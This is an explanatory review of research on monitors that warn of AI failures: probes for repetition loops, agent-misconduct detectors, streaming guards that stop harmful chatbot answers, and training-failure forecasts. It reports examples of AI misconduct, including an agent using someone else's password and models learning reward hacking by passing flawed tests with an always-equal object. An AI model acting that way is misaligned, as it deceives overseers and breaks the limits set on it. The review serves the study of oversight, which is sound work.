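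The length rule flags the last token of any answer that reaches the length limit. Every looping answer reaches it and very few healthy ones do, so the rule separates looping from healthy answers almost perfectly once they are finished. But on Apertus its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the loop starts, when the loop has already filled the rest of the answer.

None of the untrained formulas warned much more often than random alarms. The text becomes repetitive only after the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only when it starts to repeat that cycle. On Apertus and Llama, the probes seem to pick up a signal that appears earlier. On Mistral, they caught 99% of the loops, but mostly after onset, so they work there as detectors rather than as early warnings.

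A more compute-intensive version of the probe also trains small adjustments to the layers below it, which requires a second pass through those layers. Its median alarm came 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 182 tokens before on Llama, but still 44 tokens after the onset on Mistral. On Apertus it flagged 58% of the last 256 tokens before the onset, compared with 19% for the simple probe. The early-warning rate rose only from .66 to .72, because many of the extra flags fell in answers that already had an early alarm.

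### Same AUROC, opposite timing

De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of three Apertus probes to show how little AUROC depends on timing. They kept the highest score in each answer and moved or removed the others. When they shuffled the scores within each answer, 95% to 96% of first alarms came before the onset. When they removed all but the highest score, only 1% to 2% did. AUROC was the same in both cases because each answer's highest score had not changed.

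Choosing a probe by AUROC is therefore risky. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe by AUROC on validation data, and then by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged on test data. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of .33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they ranked the probes by that share on validation data too, agreement with the test ranking rose to a τ of .94.

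### How fragile the warnings are

Warnings before the onset depend on a fairly generous false-alarm limit. With a 1% limit instead of 5%, the simple probe's median alarm comes 38 tokens after the onset on Apertus, 250 after on Llama and 300 after on Mistral. The probes that need more compute don't warn before most loops at that limit either. With a 10% limit, the simple probe's median alarm moves to 253 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 368 before on Llama, but even some untrained formulas start to look useful. Two of the repetition measures warn before just over half of the loops on Llama, compared with 37% for random alarms.

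The simple probes also did worse on new kinds of task. On programming contests and medical questions, which De Negri and colleagues had left out of training, the early-warning rate fell to .46 on Apertus, .20 on Llama and .12 on Mistral, the last of which is below the .20 of random alarms. The threshold may explain part of the drop. Only about 0.3% of healthy answers to these prompts raised an alarm, so the threshold was much stricter than the 5% limit required.

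### Does an alarm before the onset count?

An alarm at step 8 of the billing run, when the agent searches for configuration files, would lower a monitor's early rate in StepShield and raise its early-warning rate in PREWARN. Felicia and colleagues regard such an alarm as a false alarm that happens to occur in a failing run, whereas De Negri and colleagues regard it as the only kind that can prevent the whole failure. (They say Itkin's study of hallucinations counts it as a miss.) Either view could be right, depending on whether step 8 contains evidence of what is about to happen.

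Matched healthy runs are a good way to test whether alarms before the onset are warnings. They are not if the monitor raises alarms just as often in healthy runs of the same task. In StepShield's main test, the judge raised an alarm before the onset in about 7 of 108 failing runs, and at any step in 6 of 108 healthy ones. The patterns raised an alarm before the onset in at most 72 failing runs, and at any step in 84 healthy ones. So Felicia and colleagues are right to give these alarms no credit in their own data. A better comparison would count alarms in each healthy run only up to the step where its failing partner goes wrong.

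For loops, by contrast, most of the early alarms can't be false alarms that fell in a looping answer by chance. On Apertus, the simple probe raised an alarm before the onset in 66% of looping answers, but it raised one at any point in only 5.6% of healthy answers. Even on Mistral, the figures were 26% and 5.2%.

Early-warning rates can also be compared with those of random alarms. If onsets usually come late in a run, random alarms will often precede them, as the random early-warning rate of .34 on Llama shows. But random alarms are equally likely at every token, whereas the probes flagged tokens at a higher rate the longer a healthy answer went on. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically start after a healthy answer would have ended, so some of the probes' early alarms may be responses to the length of the answer so far rather than signs of an approaching loop. A comparison with healthy answers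 to the same prompts, at the same position, would help separate the two explanations.

### Looking for real precursors

The most direct way to test whether a prefix contains a warning is to continue from it many times. Suppose the company restarts the billing agent from step 8 in a sandbox 100 times. If the agent logs in with somebody else's password in 60 of those runs, an alarm at step 8 is well founded, even if the agent doesn't do so in a particular run. If it does so in only 2 of the 100, the alarm was probably luck.

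*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this idea to 47 failing runs by coding agents, each 40 to 100 steps long. The decisive step came, at the median, 28% of the way through the run. Four runs were lost within the first five steps, and no run was lost only at the last step. An alarm halfway through such a run would usually come too late. The agent solved these tasks between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, so the result may not apply to very easy or very hard tasks. The result is also about failure to complete a task, and misconduct may follow a different pattern.

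Cutting runs off before the onset takes less work. The runs in *PreAct-Bench* stop just before the first openly unethical act, so a judge can beat chance only by using signals from earlier in the run. In synthetic data, those signals may be artefacts. When a model is instructed to write a failing run, the instruction can affect its wording from the first step, and that wording may give the ending away. StepShield has the same weakness because the early steps of its paired failing and healthy runs are not identical.

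An example from medicine shows the risk of skipping this check. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis. The model's AUROC was .87 over all its predictions, but .62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For those made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was .47, slightly worse than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

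### Run length as a giveaway

The length rule can reach a nearly perfect AUROC using length alone. The effect is smaller for agents, but large enough to distort results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones across three coding agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found gaps of 14% to 112% across 19 agents and attributed part of the effect to difficulty, since harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. In a comparison of successful and failed agents on the same tasks, the failed runs were shorter.

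In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif measured how much of a monitor's performance comes from length. Their monitor compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs and uses the most unusual step as the score for the run. They tested it on 660 finished customer-service runs:

| Score | AUROC | AUROC after removing length |
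| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript length | .640 | – |
| Number of steps | .716 | – |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | .551 | .543 |
| Activations | .787 | .679 |

To remove the effect of length, they predicted each score from the logarithm of the transcript's length and ranked the runs by the residuals. This eliminated more than a third of the activation score's advantage over chance, but the score still did better than the text measure.

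Transcript length isn't a stable signal of failure either. On airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, length had an AUROC of .740. On retail tasks, its AUROC was .456 because failing runs were slightly shorter. A monitor that relies on length may therefore stop working when a company gives its agents different tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates whether a task is hard from whether a particular run is going wrong, which a single AUROC mixes together. After one, three, five and ten turns, three simple length features beat the best activation probe by .03 to .09 in AUROC over all tasks combined. Among runs of the same task, however, length had an AUROC of only .502 to .503, about chance. EarlyEval, an existing predictor, reached .72 over all tasks before the agent had done anything, but exactly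 .500 within tasks, because all runs of a task look the same at that point. A score from before the first action can therefore help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but it can't detect a run that is going wrong.

The same paper shows that testing a monitor after a fixed percentage of each run leaks the run's final length into the early score. In one of its tests, final length alone had an AUROC of .614, while scores taken after a fixed number of turns or tokens had AUROCs of .566 and .571.

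*Last Step Matters* (2026) uses such percentages to study whether an agent's uncertainty predicts failure. It concludes that early uncertainty does not predict failure, although the confidence an agent states at its last step does, with an average AUROC of .85. A leak would normally make early scores look better than they are, so it doesn't cast doubt on this negative result. A positive result from the same design would need a second test at fixed step numbers.

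### Averages over detected runs only

Like the delay that Schirmer and colleagues measured, the early intervention rate covers only the failing runs that a monitor detects. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all failing runs with a timely alarm. Felicia and colleagues report both numbers, and the product changes the ranking of their judges on the main test:

| Judge | Recall | Early rate, detected runs | Early rate, all failing runs |
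| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | .89 | .85 |
| o4-mini | 88% | .97 | .85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | .93 | .86 |

The three have practically equal early rates when measured over all failing runs, although o4-mini looks clearly best by the usual early rate. Its advantage is a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 5.6% for the others.

The tokens-saved metric is even more selective. The 847 patterns appear to save 79% of tokens, but that average excludes all alarms raised before the onset, which were most of their alarms.

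De Negri and colleagues also calculate their early-warning rate from the looping answers that a monitor detects, but they mark any monitor that detects fewer than 90% of loops and leave it out of the comparison. This matters for random alarms, which go off in only about a third of looping answers. Across all looping answers on Apertus, random alarms warn before the loop starts in about 8%, compared with 66% for the simple probe.

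### When nobody agrees on the onset

Every measure of timing depends on which step counts as the onset of the violation. In the billing run, the onset is step 9 if the violation is the login. If the company's rules already forbid searching for passwords, the onset is step 8, and an alarm at step 8 is a detection rather than an early warning.

In StepShield, reviewers agreed closely on the onset of the violation (Cohen's kappa of .82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). However, the reviewers were four of the paper's authors, and the model that wrote each run had been told where to put the violation. The main text says that experts reviewed every run, but according to the appendix they reviewed only the runs that an automatic check had flagged and a 20% sample of the rest.

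The language model Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onsets of the repetition loops, and human reviewers then checked them. The reviewers kept Claude's onset in 74% of the looping answers from Apertus, 87% from Mistral and 92% from Llama. The true agreement may be lower, because the reviewers saw Claude's onset before choosing their own, and only one person read each answer.

Most corrections were small, but on Apertus the labelling model placed ten of 139 onsets 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. When an onset is labelled too late, an alarm that came after the true onset can appear to have come before it. On the programming and medical prompts, the simple probe's median alarm on Apertus came 68 tokens before the onset with the model's labels, but 33 tokens after it with the corrected labels. That test had only about 25 looping answers, so a few labels were enough to reverse the conclusion.

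One solution is to mark the onset as a range of steps instead of a single step. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends this for medical AI, where a condition becomes recognisable somewhere between two times. An alarm before the earliest plausible onset is a warning, one after the latest is a detection, and one in between is undecided. If the company's reviewers place the onset in the billing run at step 8 or 9, only an alarm at step 7 or earlier would certainly be a warning.

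Some failures have no onset. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failing customer-service runs to find the first change to the database after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the researchers by convention labelled the point where it gave up. On three of their datasets, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading any of the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, this rule did little better than chance. Lead time to the onset has no clear meaning for an agent that stops too soon, so a company would have to measure how much time or money an earlier alarm would have saved.

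### What a report on a monitor should state

- How the researchers defined the onset, who marked it, and how far apart independent reviewers placed it.
- The false-alarm rate per run on test data, and which data set the threshold.
- The share of all failing runs with a first alarm before the onset, soon after it, later, and never. With all four numbers, readers can decide for themselves whether to credit alarms before the onset.
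- How often the monitor raises an alarm by the same step in healthy runs of the same tasks, and how random alarms with the same false-alarm rate would do.
- The results of a rule that reads only length, and the monitor's AUROC within single tasks.
- How many steps the intervention takes, and what harm the agent can do in that time.
- The base rate in the test data, because it affects how many alarms are correct.

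## Stopping a harmful answer while it is being written

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and the user usually reads it as it appears. If a guard checks only the complete answer, the user may have read or copied harmful text before the guard deletes it. Checking during writing can stop the text earlier, but the guard then has to judge an unfinished answer.

An answer that begins "The easiest way into a locked car is" could continue with "to call a locksmith" or with instructions for a thief. The user's question helps predict which, but not conclusively, because many people ask about their own cars, and a model may start to answer a thief and then refuse.

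### Why a good classifier fails on fragments

Most guards are trained on complete answers. The simplest way to use one while an answer is being written is to run it on the text so far after every token, as if that text were the complete answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried this with a classifier based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them complete, but stopped 36.8% of them when it checked them after every token.

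*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in StreamSafe, its own collection of answers, many of which include the model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, an existing guard, had an F1 of 95.3% on complete answers, but it stopped 45.4% of the harmless ones when it checked them sentence by sentence. On XSTest, another of the paper's test sets, it stopped only 5.2% of harmless answers, so the share depends heavily on the kind of answer.

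One likely cause is that the classifier has had little training on text that breaks off in the middle, so it may judge a description of a crime before the warning that follows has been written. The other is that false alarms build up over repeated checks. Training on fragments removes most of the problem. A guard that Li and colleagues trained this way also checks after every token but stops only 2.3% of harmless answers.

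Rereading also takes a lot of computation. If a guard rereads a 1,024-token answer from the beginning after every 32 tokens, it processes 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the answer. A streaming guard keeps its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once.

### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues call their guard the Streaming Content Monitor. They trained it on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with answers, which they built as follows:

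1. Collect answers that already have an overall label, harmful or harmless.
2. Have a language model label every sentence.
3. Discard any answer whose sentence labels contradict its overall label.
4. In each harmful sentence, mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless.

If a guide for car thieves includes "Wait until the owner leaves", the labels mark "wait", "owner" and "leaves" as harmful. None of these words is harmful by itself, so the guard has to learn from the context.

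During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and a penalty keeps the two in agreement:

penalty = −ln(1 − c + cm).

Here c is the estimated probability that the complete answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any single token. If c is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest score is 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The guard therefore learns to flag at least one token in every answer it classifies as harmful. Without this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%, but it also stopped 0.7% of harmless ones instead of 2.3%.

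The guard stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. As k rises, precision increases from about .84 to .98 and recall falls from about .99 to .91. Li and colleagues chose the k from 1 to 10 that worked best on validation data. On average, the guard stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. The harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words, so a user would typically have seen about 75 words.

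The low false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless answers and kept 16,245. Most of this loss seems to come from the consistency check in step 3, which removes every harmless answer that contains a harmful-looking sentence. Those answers are the most likely to cause false alarms. The same selection may have improved the results for the calibrated thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues tested on FineHarm.

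### Judging at the end of each sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision. Their guard, SentGuard, reads the question and the answer so far whenever a sentence ends.

Yu and colleagues trained the guard on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Each has a label of safe, uncertain or unsafe for the text up to that point, and labels for the type of harm and the strength of the evidence. For harmful answers, they took more fragments from around the first unsafe sentence so that the guard could learn where an answer becomes unsafe. They trained it first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones.

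Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, one of the five, adding partial conversations to the training data raised the share caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. The comparison doesn't report the false-alarm rates needed to tell whether this gain came only from a lower threshold. Yu and colleagues say it didn't, because the gains persist in later sentences, but a lower threshold could also produce that pattern.

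Stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the benchmark. This range mostly reflects the length of the answers:

| Benchmark | Share of answer read | Tokens saved | Tokens read (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |

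SentGuard needed roughly 20 tokens on every benchmark. It saved seven times as many tokens on WildGuardTest as on BeaverTails because WildGuardTest's answers are much longer.

### Forecasting how the answer will continue

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, developed, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Its training labels come from sampled continuations:

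1. Cut an answer off after some token.
2. Have four language models write four continuations each.
3. Have an existing guard score each of the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1.
4. Use the average score as the label for the fragment.

If 12 of the 16 continuations of the locked-car fragment instruct a thief and score 1, and the other four score 0, the label is their average, 0.75. At the end of the original answer, the label is 1 if that answer was harmful and 0 if it was not.

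StreamGuard scores an answer after every token and stops it after two unsafe scores in a row. Kavumba and colleagues tested its timing on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 95.1% of them and stopped 92.6% by the end of that sentence. It also stopped 4.5% of the harmless answers in XSTest, many of which share vocabulary with harmful requests.

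### How the three compare

| | Streaming Content Monitor | SentGuard | StreamGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels | Harmful words | Safety of the text so far | Average harm of 16 continuations |
| Decides after | Each token | Each sentence | Each token |
| Harmful answers caught | 97.2% | 90.5% within two sentences | 95.1% |
| Harmless answers stopped | 2.3% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Text released before the stop | 18% of the answer | About 0.7 sentences | 92.6% stopped by the end of the first harmful sentence |

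These figures aren't comparable across guards because each comes from different test data. XSTest is the only set on which the SentGuard and StreamGuard papers both report false alarms, and their rates are nearly equal, at 4.6% and 4.5%.

Both papers also use the streaming version of Qwen3Guard as a baseline. SentGuard caught far more harmful answers within two sentences than Qwen3Guard did (90.5% against 69.6%) and stopped slightly fewer harmless ones. Much of the gap comes from StreamSafe, which resembles SentGuard's training data, and from WildGuardTest. StreamGuard's advantage was smaller, with a recall of 95.1% against 92.1% and almost the same false-alarm rate.

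### Has the harm begun, or is it coming?

Qwen3Guard's streaming version learns to find the boundary where an answer becomes harmful. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its developers label the boundary in three steps:

1. Several language models continue the answer from each token. A token becomes a candidate if a guard judges at least 85% of the completed answers unsafe or controversial.
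2. A large language model reads only the text up to the candidate and judges whether it is already unsafe.
3. The first token that passes both tests is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the harmful label.

Boundary labels and forecasts therefore both start from sampled continuations. Continuations can overstate a fragment's risk, because some models will write something harmful whatever the fragment contains, so Qwen's developers added the second step. If 15 of 16 continuations of the locked-car fragment help a thief, StreamGuard's label is about 0.94. The boundary method labels the fragment safe because it doesn't yet contain instructions.

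A forecaster can stop this answer before the first instruction appears, much as De Negri and colleagues' probes tried to warn of repetition loops. It should also catch harm that comes without warning, because once an instruction is in the text, every possible completion contains it. A boundary guard can catch harm only after it appears. But with a threshold of 0.5, the forecaster would stop every answer that begins this way, including the one in 16 that recommends a locksmith. The boundary guard would let that answer through and stop the others a few words later.

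Kavumba and colleagues object that boundary labels take a lot of work to produce, depend on the models that continue and judge the answers, and are tied to one model's way of splitting text into tokens. Their own labels worked on guards built from other model families without new sampling. But forecasts also depend on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence when Llama-3-8B wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5-7B did.

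They also tried more and less alarmist labels:

| Label taken from the continuations | Stopped by the end of the first harmful sentence | Harmless answers stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Earlier stops came with more false alarms here. But with average scores, StreamGuard had no more false alarms than the boundary guard of the same size (4.5%, against 4.6%), which suggests that forecasting itself adds almost none.

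However, the tests are poorly suited to showing how often early stopping cuts off answers that would have ended well. In 91% of the answers in the timing test, the first sentence is already harmful, so there is hardly any earlier text to base a forecast on. XSTest mainly checks whether a guard overreacts to certain words. To settle the dispute, researchers would need many answers that begin dangerously and end well. A service could collect them by letting the model finish each stopped answer out of the user's sight and then judging the complete text. This is much safer than letting a suspicious agent continue, because unseen text does no damage.

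*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used a third kind of label, giving every fragment the label of the complete answer it came from. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks even an opening word like "The" as unsafe if the complete answer is harmful. PrefixGuard's labels with an unlimited horizon have the same flaw, but training on harmless examples with the same beginning should correct it. The label of the complete answer is in effect a forecast from one continuation instead of 16, so it is noisier but requires no extra sampling.

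### Holding text back until it has passed

A service can also buffer the text, delaying it slightly so that the user sees only what the guard has checked. In SentGuard's version, the model writes the first sentence into a hidden buffer, then writes the second while the guard checks the first. The first sentence appears on the user's screen only if it passes, in which case the guard moves on to the second.

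Buffering weakens the case for forecasting. The few extra words written before the boundary guard reacts do no harm if they are still in the buffer, so the guard can wait until it is clear whether the answer recommends a locksmith.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay from checking by replaying answers with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With checking and writing in parallel, only the last check added delay, so the total was 36 milliseconds. This works as long as the model takes longer to write a chunk than the guard takes to check it. For 10-token chunks, the model must therefore write fewer than about 280 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

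These figures measure when the answer finishes, but users also notice when it starts. At 20 tokens per second, the first token would normally appear after about 50 milliseconds. With a buffer, the user waits 500 milliseconds for the first 10-token chunk and another 36 for the check. Longer sentences make the wait longer. The replay also used a constant checking time, but checks may be slower on a busy live service.

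### What developers report

In tests by Qwen's developers, the streaming guard's first flag fell in the sentence people had marked in about 86% of 813 harmful answers. It did worse when the text included the model's reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. Its F1 was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete answers, which is a small loss for being able to stop an answer partway through.

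Anthropic's classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower task than general moderation. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's input and another scored the answer after every token, stopping it when the score passed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues report that, on real traffic, the system raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the research, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

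An early test of the system also showed that a correct alarm doesn't always stop the answer right away. Because of a software error, some testers received up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that uses less compute. A probe on the model's own activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers a second check rather than a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the accompanying paper, reports that this design uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on its own. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

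In one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points came from different traffic and could have been partly chance. The 0.05% is also not directly comparable with StreamGuard's 4.5%, which comes from answers that researchers chose to be confusing. Anthropic's post gives no figure for how much of a harmful answer a user sees before the system stops it.

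## Warnings of failure during model training

A false-alarm rate that suits a chatbot may be far too high for model training. If a false alarm cuts off a harmless answer, the service can write it again in seconds, but a laboratory that abandons a healthy training run can lose weeks of work.

### What a training log contains

Most training telemetry consists of curves:

- The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data.
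- The gradient norm is the size of the correction that the training algorithm computes at each step.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, known as rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The log then also contains the average reward, the length of the answers, and the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved.
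- At intervals the laboratory saves a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, and can test it on fixed tasks.

A company has few comparable training runs, even though it may have logs of thousands of agent tasks. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), training a frontier model typically occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks to months. The threshold methods described earlier need at least 19 healthy runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, and hardly any company has trained that many similar large models. A company can calibrate the threshold on small runs, but nothing guarantees that it will suit a large one.

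The curves of a healthy run also change during training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe data, then on the risky data again. The gradient norm spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched the data, and was lower throughout the safe phase. A change detector would probably have raised an alarm at both switches, although the run was going to plan.

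Because failures are scarce, some monitors learn only from healthy runs, as Dubey's does for agents. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes one such monitor for model training, which uses gradients, losses and statistics from the training algorithm. The paper's language-model experiments used at most eight GPUs, so they were much smaller than the runs where a warning would be most useful.

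### Reading the beginning of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of such warnings. It uses 682 real pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs from public experiment trackers, research repositories and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest of the curve.

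Language models forecast training curves fairly well. Compared with a forecast that repeats the last value, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the error on loss curves by 66%, and the best curve-fitting program reduced it by 62%. On the noisier reward curves, Claude Opus 5 reduced the error by 43% and the best curve-fitting program by 13%.

A forecaster can be right about the usual course of training and still miss a collapse. To find failures, Zhao and colleagues searched the logs for four signs: a sudden rise in KL divergence, a collapse in reward, a jump in loss without recovery, and non-finite values. They found 358 failed runs, of which 171 failed late enough and had complete enough logs to be tested. They drew 100 of these and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source, with the same kind of metric and data at the same points. "Failure" here means that training broke down technically,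 whether or not the model misbehaved.

In their first test, each monitor saw a stretch of log covering 10% of the planned training budget and ending some way before the failure. For the healthy partners, it saw the same stretch. The AUROCs were:

| Monitor | 2% of budget before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | .72 | .66 | .65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .73 | .67 | .67 |
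| Claude Opus 5 | .73 | .64 | .61 |
| Curve fitter (LC-PFN) | .45 | .46 | .48 |

Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Given summary statistics of the curves, they did about as well as the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At a lead of 10%, the uncertainty ranges largely overlap (.57 to .72 for the trees, .62 to .74 for GPT-5.6 Sol). The curve fitter did no better than chance, probably because it extends the curve smoothly and most of these failures are abrupt.

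The warning signs are also concentrated in the most recent telemetry. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna had AUROCs of .73 to .74 when they read the last stretch of the run before a 2% lead. Their AUROCs fell to between .53 and .56 when they read only the first 10% of the run or only its settings.

### What happened when the monitors had to decide

The second test was closer to real use. Each monitor visited each of the 300 runs at up to four checkpoints between 10% and 90% of the budget. It saw everything logged so far and could raise one alarm per run. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds on runs from other sources, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. In the results, lead, savings and losses are fractions of a run's budget:

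| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spike in the loss | 17% | .08 | .04 | .12 |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | .17 | .11 | .16 |
| Logistic regression | 35% | .10 | .09 | .08 |
| Boosted trees | 41% | .60 | .20 | .17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | .06 | .04 | .16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | .08 | .07 | .16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | .09 | .07 | .15 |

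The saving is the share of the budget between the alarm and the failure, or zero if no alarm came before the failure. The loss is the share of the budget left when a false alarm stopped a healthy run.

The trees did best but caught only 41% of failures. Random alarms at the permitted rate would catch about 20%, so the loss-spike rule was no better than chance, and Luna was barely better.

The trees' alarms had a median lead of 60% of the budget, but they may not have been reactions to an approaching failure. The trees stopped 20.5% of healthy runs and lost 17% of the budget per healthy run, so a false alarm came, on average, with about 83% of the run left. Many of their alarms must therefore have come at the first or second visit. The trees may have learned which kinds of run tend to break down, much as a score computed before an agent's first action can identify hard tasks. Knowing that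 a run is of a risky kind gives little reason to stop it at a particular moment.

Language models seem to make a related mistake by giving too much weight to a run's settings. Zhao and colleagues examined the reasons given for 90 alarms. The run's settings appeared in the reasons for 77% of false alarms but only 50% of correct early ones, where the reasons referred more to the shape of the curve and the gradient norm. An unusual learning rate is reason for suspicion, but many runs with unusual settings finish without trouble.

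Better telemetry may help more than better analysis of existing logs. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining the data, gradients, outputs and checkpoints as well as the logged curves. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* takes a similar approach. For example, it measures how evenly a model's router spreads each token over its specialised subnetworks, and it reports that such measures changed before the usual training indicators got worse.

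### A monitor that reads the answer

A simple threshold on KL divergence beat the tree-based models, catching 51% of failures. But Zhao and colleagues leave it out of the ranking because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures.

Suppose a run counts as failed once its KL divergence passes 10. A monitor that raises an alarm at 5 will catch every run in which the value climbs gradually, because it has to pass 5 on the way to 10. The alarm shows that the KL divergence was rising, but not that the model was getting worse. A threshold that caught all 38 of these failures, and flagged the other 62 failed runs only as often as healthy ones, would have an overall recall of about 50%. The observed 51% is therefore compatible with a rule that can't distinguish any other kind of failure from a healthy run.

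A threshold on KL divergence is still reasonable if keeping the model close to its starting point is itself the laboratory's goal. To show that crossing the threshold predicts damage, researchers would need to identify damage by a measure other than KL divergence, such as the model's results on held-out tasks.

### Signs of reward hacking

Training curves can look healthy while a model learns reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. The reward curve rises whether the model is learning the task or learning to hack the reward.

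Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them when the programs passed a flawed set of tests. They used a stricter set, which played no part in training, to check whether the programs worked. The share of programs passing the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share passing the strict tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The hacking rate rose to about 65% over the last sixty steps.

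The proposed warning sign is the model's knowledge of its tests. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model a task with a proposed program and asked whether the program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how somebody could exploit any difference between being correct and passing the tests. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. Scores rose first on correctness, then on test acceptance, and then on exploitation, all before hacking became sustained. When a checkpoint had high scores but little visible hacking, later checkpoints showed a lot of hacking.

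A warning that comes before sustained hacking can still come after the first hack. In one example, where the model has to sort a list, it already submits an object that compares as equal to anything at step 40, and it treats this as a correct solution. It doesn't state until step 140 that the object sorts nothing and that the tests will accept it anyway. The relation across checkpoints also doesn't supply an alarm threshold, so a laboratory would have to set one using other runs. False alarms are likely, because a model can also use what it has learned about its tests to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user.

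EleutherAI, a research group, tried to measure hacking while it was still too rare to observe. It trained a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning for the same problems. The original model then attempted the problems, starting from the first few words of the copy's reasoning. The estimated hacking rate is the share of these attempts that end in an exploit, with each attempt weighted by how probable its opening words are under the original model relative to the copy.

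Early estimates failed as measurements because they were up to 100,000 times too low, but their trend was much more useful. By about step 14, the slope of the trend separated exploit types that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 1.00. The average exploit rate was about 0.5% at that point and passed 10% between steps 44 and 76, so the warning came roughly 30 to 60 steps ahead.

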